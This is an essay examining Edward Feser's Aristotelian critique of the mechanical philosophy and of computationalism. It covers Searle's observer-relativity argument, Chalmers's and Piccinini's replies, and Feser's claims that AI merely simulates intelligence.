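Detlefsen's *Teleology and natures in Descartes' Sixth Meditation* discusses an influential 2001 reading of this passage by Alison Simmons. Simmons argued that Descartes gave the union of mind and body an end of its own, which is to keep the body in a condition that lets the mind stay joined to it. Sensations such as pain and thirst serve this end. To reconcile this with Descartes's ban on final causes in physics, Simmons distinguishes God's reasons for making a thing from the ends of the thing he makes. For example, God may have made eyes because he wanted his creatures to get around by seeing. Physicists should not guess at that reason, but they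 can still ask whether eyes help the creature survive. Survival is then an end "with which (not for which)" God creates the creature.

If Simmons is right, Descartes left at least one intrinsic end in nature. That end is harder to concede than a human plan or intention, because nobody decides to be thirsty. Detlefsen finds the approach promising but sees a difficulty. If the union has its end because God gave it one, we still seem to be explaining thirst by God's purposes, which Descartes said we cannot know. On Aquinas's view, God can give a thing an end that we then find in the thing itself, which suggests a way out.

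The exception for humans does little to weaken Feser's wider argument. On Simmons's reading, clocks, dogs and human bodies without souls still have no ends, and the human end depends on the body's union with a mind. A materialist who keeps Descartes's view of matter rejects the immaterial mind, so on that view the thirsty patient has no more of an end than a faulty clock does.

Descartes's complaint about final causes also does not apply to Feser's version of them. According to Schmaltz, in *Descartes's Critique of Scholastic Teleology*, Descartes thought that scholastic explanations came from a confused sense that inanimate bodies contain "little souls" that know where they are going. Feser attributes final causes to acorns and match heads without claiming that they know anything.

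### What the mechanists kept

The founders of the mechanical philosophy learned a good deal from Aristotelians. Johnson points out that the oldest surviving textbook on mechanics, the *Mechanical Problems*, is by Aristotle or an early member of his school. He says it demonstrably influenced Descartes, citing a 2005 essay by the historian Helen Hattab. Feser doesn't mention this, though he does grant that Aristotelians never denied that natural things are like machines in some respects. The influence might even help Feser's case, because the *Mechanical Problems* explains devices such as levers, which people use to get results that nature would not produce alone, while Descartes used mechanics to explain nature itself.

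Hobbes also had Aristotelian sources. Cees Leijenhorst traced his natural philosophy to its late Aristotelian setting in *The Mechanization of Aristotelianism* (2002), and Duncan argues that his scientific method owed much to Jacopo Zabarella, a sixteenth-century Aristotelian. Duncan adds that Hobbes used this method in a system containing only bodies, their motions and efficient causes. Hobbes also rejected some Aristotelians' view that a quality could, by a miracle, exist without a body. His debt to the Aristotelians does not extend to the forms and ends that matter to Feser, so it counts mainly against Feser's more sweeping remarks about the abandonment of Aristotelianism.

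Jessica Riskin, a historian of science, questions whether mechanism meant passive matter. *The Restless Clock* (2016) describes one tradition in which matter is inert and gets its order from an outside designer, and another in which living machines are active and responsive, and keep themselves going. Riskin thinks modern science adopted the passive view of matter but dropped the designer who had made sense of it. This criticism is close to Feser's complaint about atheistic mechanism.

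Feser has a reply to Riskin in his 2026 essay, where he counts the appeal to outside influences among the themes that mechanists later dropped as inessential. A machine can be active without having an end of its own. But his own metaphysics makes it hard to separate activity from ends. Feser (2013) says that a thing's substantial form is the immediate ground of both its causal powers and its directedness, so a thing without such a form has neither. In his minimal sense of teleology, a cause has an end simply by being directed toward its characteristic effect. On this view, anyone who thinks that matter has powers of its own is committed to intrinsic ends in nature, whether they admit it or not.

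By this standard, many mechanists never removed purpose from nature. As McDonough describes them, they thought that rocks and fire had causal powers by nature and denied only that such things had ends. Feser can reply that they were inconsistent, because their physics depended on something they denied in their philosophy. But he would then be arguing about what they were entitled to believe, rather than reporting what they believed, and he would need to show that a causal power really is a kind of directedness.

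## From purposeless matter to the mind as software

Feser's most detailed argument that nature still needs forms and ends starts from present-day science. Biologists describe the genome as a program, and neuroscientists describe the brain as processing information. Feser thinks these descriptions can be literally true, but only if the mechanical view of matter is false. He presented the argument in July 2014 at a symposium in Berkeley, where John Searle, the philosopher whose work it builds on, also spoke. Feser (2016), in *Aristotle, Searle, and computation in Nova et Vetera*, gives the opening and the plan of the published paper. The argument has four steps:

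1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. Nothing in physics makes a physical state a symbol. It is a symbol only for someone who uses or interprets it as one, so computation is observer-relative.
3. Yet computational descriptions seem to pick out real patterns in brains, genomes and other natural things.
4. Both of these can hold only if nature contains something like Aristotle's formal and final causes.

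Gaine's reply to the paper, about God as a craftsman, disputes none of these steps.

Feser objects that computationalists keep the mechanists' view of matter while relying on what that view excluded. He does not ask scientists to give up computational description. In *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, Feser (2017) tells anyone who regards the brain or the genome as a computer that "you are really an Aristotelian whether you realize it or not".

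### Searle on symbols

The second step comes from a lecture that Searle (1990) published as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He begins with Alan Turing's definition of a computer as a machine that follows a program to read and rewrite 0s and 1s on a tape. A laptop contains voltages that people can treat as 0s and 1s, not the digits themselves. Cogs, water pipes or, as one cognitive scientist suggested, pigeons trained to peck could serve the same purpose.

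Searle thinks computationalists should worry more than they do about the range of materials a computer can be made from. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s.

Searle draws two conclusions. The first is that everything computes. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program. He admits that a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result. His second conclusion is that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass, and he thinks no stricter definition will change that. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who sits on it. Similarly, a pattern in the brain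 might match a program, but the brain would be running the program only under somebody's interpretation. Preston, a critic of Searle, also distinguishes these two arguments.

Both conclusions differ from Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program. Searle concludes from this thought experiment that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He assumed then that computers do manipulate symbols, but by 1990 he thought that whether they do also depends on us.

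Computationalists often reply by breaking a task into simpler ones. A machine multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. It adds by converting the numbers into binary and applying simple rules, and at the lowest level it only switches between 0 and 1, which seems to take no intelligence. Searle answers that someone still has to count those states as 0 and 1. A laptop's user does this, but the brain has no user. He says that a nail hit by a hammer doesn't compute how far to travel into the board, although we could describe it that way.

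### One circuit, two readings

A small circuit shows what is left to the interpreter. It has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
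| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the circuit computes AND, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the same circuit computes OR, because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. A physicist who measured every voltage would not find out which of these it computes; engineers settle that by convention.

The physics still rules out at least half of the sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. If "high" has to mean the same thing on every wire, only AND and OR fit this circuit. Even if each wire can have its own code, only eight functions fit, and no code will make the circuit compute "exactly one of the inputs is 1". So the example supports Searle's claim that interpretation plays a part, but not the idea that anything can compute anything.

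### Why Feser does not stop with Searle

Searle concludes that the question whether the brain is a computer has no clear sense. Feser thinks anyone who accepts the mechanical picture should conclude the same. But a reader of Feser's blog quotes a passage from the paper in which Feser says Searle would also have to show that there are no good arguments on the other side. Feser believes there are some.

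Feser argues from the way scientists talk about nature. *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a hostile commentary by a programmer, quotes two of his examples. Computer scientists distinguish a bug from a feature, and if that distinction applies to natural things, so does the one between software and hardware. Algorithms also have outcomes they are meant to reach. A biologist who calls a mutation a copying error, for instance, implies that the copying was supposed to go differently. In a laptop, the programmer's purposes determine what counts as an error. Nobody programmed the genome in that sense, so Feser concludes that the standard must belong to the genome itself, as an end it has by nature.

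Feser had made a shorter version of this argument in 2009, in *Computers, minds, and Aristotle* on What's Wrong with the World. He argues that information is always about something and that an algorithm's rules lead to an end, so a materialist who says that information and algorithms really exist in matter has accepted final causes. He was pleased to find the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describing information as "Aristotle redivivus" (Aristotle come back to life), on the grounds that the concept treats the soul as the form of the body.

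The argument is weakest in its claim about real patterns. Searle also accepts the patterns, and denies only that a pattern by itself amounts to computing. To draw an Aristotelian conclusion from them, Feser needs the stronger claim that the genome literally contains information and instructions. A biologist could say that these words are useful shorthand. Feser points out that Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information, said his technical notion had nothing to do with information in the ordinary sense. Feser concludes that materialists cannot use Shannon's theory to explain meaning, but the same point shows that scientists can measure information without supposing that it is about anything.

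Feser's position has the curious implication that computation might be intrinsic to a genome or a brain but not to a computer. A genome or a brain belongs to a natural thing with natural ends, whereas a computer's ends all come from us. Feser acknowledges that his view of minds and computers is more complicated than his remark about a category mistake suggests. He also does not think that computation in the brain would explain thought. He argues separately that physical facts never determine what a thought means, and that thought is therefore not physical.

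### Chalmers and causal structure

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued since the 1990s that a physical system performs a computation when its causal structure matches the structure of the computation, and that this doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The match has to cover what the system would do given other inputs as well as what it actually does. Searle's wall may happen to pass through states that someone could line up with a run of WordStar, but pressing a different key would not change the wall in the right way. Similarly, a circuit computes AND only if it would respond correctly to all four pairs of inputs, including pairs it never receives.

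A reader of Feser's blog makes the same point using the example of a robot. The robot's behaviour depends on the voltages in its memory, not on the paths of individual atoms there. We can discover this by studying causes, and the reader sees no reason not to call what happens to those voltages computation.

This answers the wall objection, but it does not settle whether the circuit computes AND or OR, since both readings fit its causal structure equally well. Chalmers could say that no choice is necessary because the two readings describe one causal structure, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. Searle would object that Chalmers has only redescribed the physics and called it computation. That dispute is partly about the word "computation", but Chalmers has kept what a computationalist most needs, a structure that the brain really has and that a machine could share.

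Feser might call that structure a form, and it is one in the sense that an arrangement of gears is. But the mechanists never denied that matter has arrangements. Locke explained the colour of an almond by the arrangement of its parts. If such an arrangement is enough to count as a form, computationalism doesn't revive any Aristotelian idea that Locke had given up.

Feser's minimal kind of final cause doesn't determine what the voltages mean either. If a cause is directed only toward its characteristic effect, then two high inputs are directed toward a high output whether high means 1 or 0. He needs a richer kind of final cause, such as the circuit's purpose.

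Another of Feser's arguments makes that need clearer. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, invented a function called "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers up to a certain size and 5 for larger ones. Feser says that no physical feature of a machine can determine which of the two it is computing. The programmer who wrote the *Notes* replies that the wiring would differ, and for an ideal machine that seems right. But real machines overheat and wear out. If an adding machine starts to print 5 for very large numbers, its wiring and condition explain why, but we also have to know its function to judge whether it has broken down or is doing what it should.

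### Piccinini and function

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of cognitive science, defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule that depends only on certain differences between them, such as high and low voltage. The inputs don't have to mean anything. On this view, a wall does not compute, because it has no such function, and an adding machine that prints the wrong answer is malfunctioning. The choice between AND and OR is not a problem for this view, because the circuit's function can be to give a high output only when both inputs are high, whatever we call the voltages.

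Piccinini thinks naturalists can explain functions. On his account, the heart's function is to pump blood because this regularly helps animals survive and reproduce. Parts of the brain could have computing functions for the same reason.

Feser would probably answer that this concedes his point. To say what a heart is for is to give its final cause, and he argues in *Aristotle's Revenge* that biology cannot do without such notions. Daniel Dennett, who rejected Aristotelian purposes, also gives him some unexpected support. As Feser reports, Dennett held that physical facts determine neither the function of a heart nor the meaning of a word, and concluded that there is no objective fact about either.

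A naturalist can reply that "function" here only names a pattern of ordinary causes. On one common account, hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and the animals that had them left descendants with hearts. This explains today's hearts by past events, without any directedness toward the future. Functions of this kind may not be precise enough to explain what a thought is about, as Dennett worried. Piccinini needs less from them, because on his account a system can compute without its states meaning anything.

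So the last step of the 2016 argument does not establish its conclusion. Searle's point does show that anyone who claims the brain is a computer as a matter of objective fact has to say what makes it one, and that a list of physical states is not enough. Causal structure and biological function are both candidates. The argument from computation does not rule them out, so Feser needs his other arguments, that causes are already directed toward their effects and that biological purpose cannot be reduced to ordinary causes.

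### What Feser says about AI

In his essays on artificial intelligence, Feser mostly leaves these questions about nature aside. In 2013 he reviewed *How to Create a Mind* by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, for *First Things*. Kurzweil explains thinking as pattern recognition, and Feser's objection relied on the Aristotelian distinction between a concept and a mental image. Any triangle you picture has particular angles, while the concept of a triangle applies to every triangle. When Feser (2013) announced the review on his blog, a reader replied that a concept might be just a higher level of pattern recognition. This dispute is about what concepts are and has little to do with the mechanical philosophy.

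Feser returned to the subject in 2019. He reviewed *The AI Delusion* by the economist Gary Smith, who argues that computers find patterns in data but cannot judge whether the patterns make sense. In the essay "Artificial intelligence and magical thinking" he compared AI with stage magic, and he did so again in February 2026.

In a *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, by which they meant roughly the ability to do almost every cognitive task that a human can do. Feser (2026) replies in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that this definition is circular, because "cognitive" already means "requiring intelligence". He adds that it doesn't separate intelligence from a good imitation, just as "yellow metal" doesn't separate gold from pyrite, and that it lists what intelligence makes possible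 instead of saying what intelligence is. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

He then argues that we already know machines lack it. Stage magicians such as Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, which can only simulate magic, however good the trick is. An AI system, he says, responds to the physical properties of words and not to their meanings. It can write like a person because those properties usually match the meanings, as when the letters "love" express the concept of love. When they don't match, the program can be "tripped up", which reveals that it understood nothing. More data may remove such mistakes, but in Feser's view it only makes the simulation more convincing.

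The reply rests on simulation and on the difference between syntax and semantics. It does not mention Descartes or Hobbes, or use the claim that symbols are observer-relative. Feser's June 2026 essay *Leo XIV contra new Babel* is about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on the information age. Its discussion of the pope's remarks on AI also leaves out the history of mechanism and refers readers to *Immortal Souls* for the arguments. Feser's historical parallel is with the industrial capitalism that Leo XIII addressed in the nineteenth century. The pope's reasons also differ from Feser's. He says that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships.

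The stage-magic comparison assumes part of what Feser has to prove. We know that sleight of hand is not magic because we know what magic would require, but what understanding requires is in dispute. Brain cells also respond to the physical properties of the signals that reach them, not to their meaning. If that rules out understanding in a machine, it seems to rule it out in a brain. Feser has an answer, since he thinks that a human being is a natural substance and that thought is not physical, but that answer relies on his metaphysics rather than on a "simple and straightforward conceptual point" about how computers work.

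### Proofs and understanding

One reader commented under the February post that language models "can't even add". *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A machine that finds such a proof can still make silly mistakes about the word "love", but it is no longer plausible that a lack of understanding will always show in a machine's work.

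The proof does not refute Feser's main claim. By his account, something can have the abilities that normally come with intelligence without being intelligent, just as heavy water is clear and liquid at room temperature but is not ordinary water. Mathematical proof also depends heavily on form. Searle noted in 1990 that, within known limits, logicians can mirror relations of meaning between propositions with formal relations between sentences. That is why a computer can check a proof without understanding it. Finding a proof is harder than checking one, but success at finding proofs does not by itself show that the machine understands the symbols.

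If a machine's success shows only that the simulation has improved, then a failure shows only that the simulation was not yet good enough, so Feser cannot count the failures as evidence for his view. One reader asked him to name a task that computers will never perform because it requires intelligence. Another replied that Feser's claim is not about what machines can do. This seems to be the best way to read him, but it means that his case against machine understanding must rest on philosophical argument alone.

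### Descent and shared assumptions

Feser makes two claims about computationalism that are easy to confuse. The historical claim is that the theory descends from the mechanical philosophers and inherited their view of matter. He also makes the conceptual claim that anyone who shares this view, wherever they got it, will be unable to say what makes a physical state a symbol. He moves between these claims in his 2009 essay, where he quotes Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, on a "300-year rift between matter and mattering" that opened with Descartes, and adds that the rejection of Aristotle opened it.

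The two claims rest on different evidence. Hobbes's comparison of reasoning with reckoning bears on the historical claim, as would a letter showing what Turing had read. Searle argued that computation is observer-relative from Turing's definition of a computer, not from seventeenth-century history, so his argument would be just as good if computationalism had come entirely from twentieth-century logic. Feser (2011) also presents the conceptual choice without the history. Directedness is either unreal, real but outside nature, or real and part of nature, and he thinks a consistent naturalist has to say it is unreal.

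The historical claim could also be true even if the conceptual one does not apply to every successor of the mechanists. Braitenberg's science took over much of their method, yet he thought that information brought back Aristotle's union of matter and form. If he was right, Searle's argument against computation in purposeless matter does not apply to his view.
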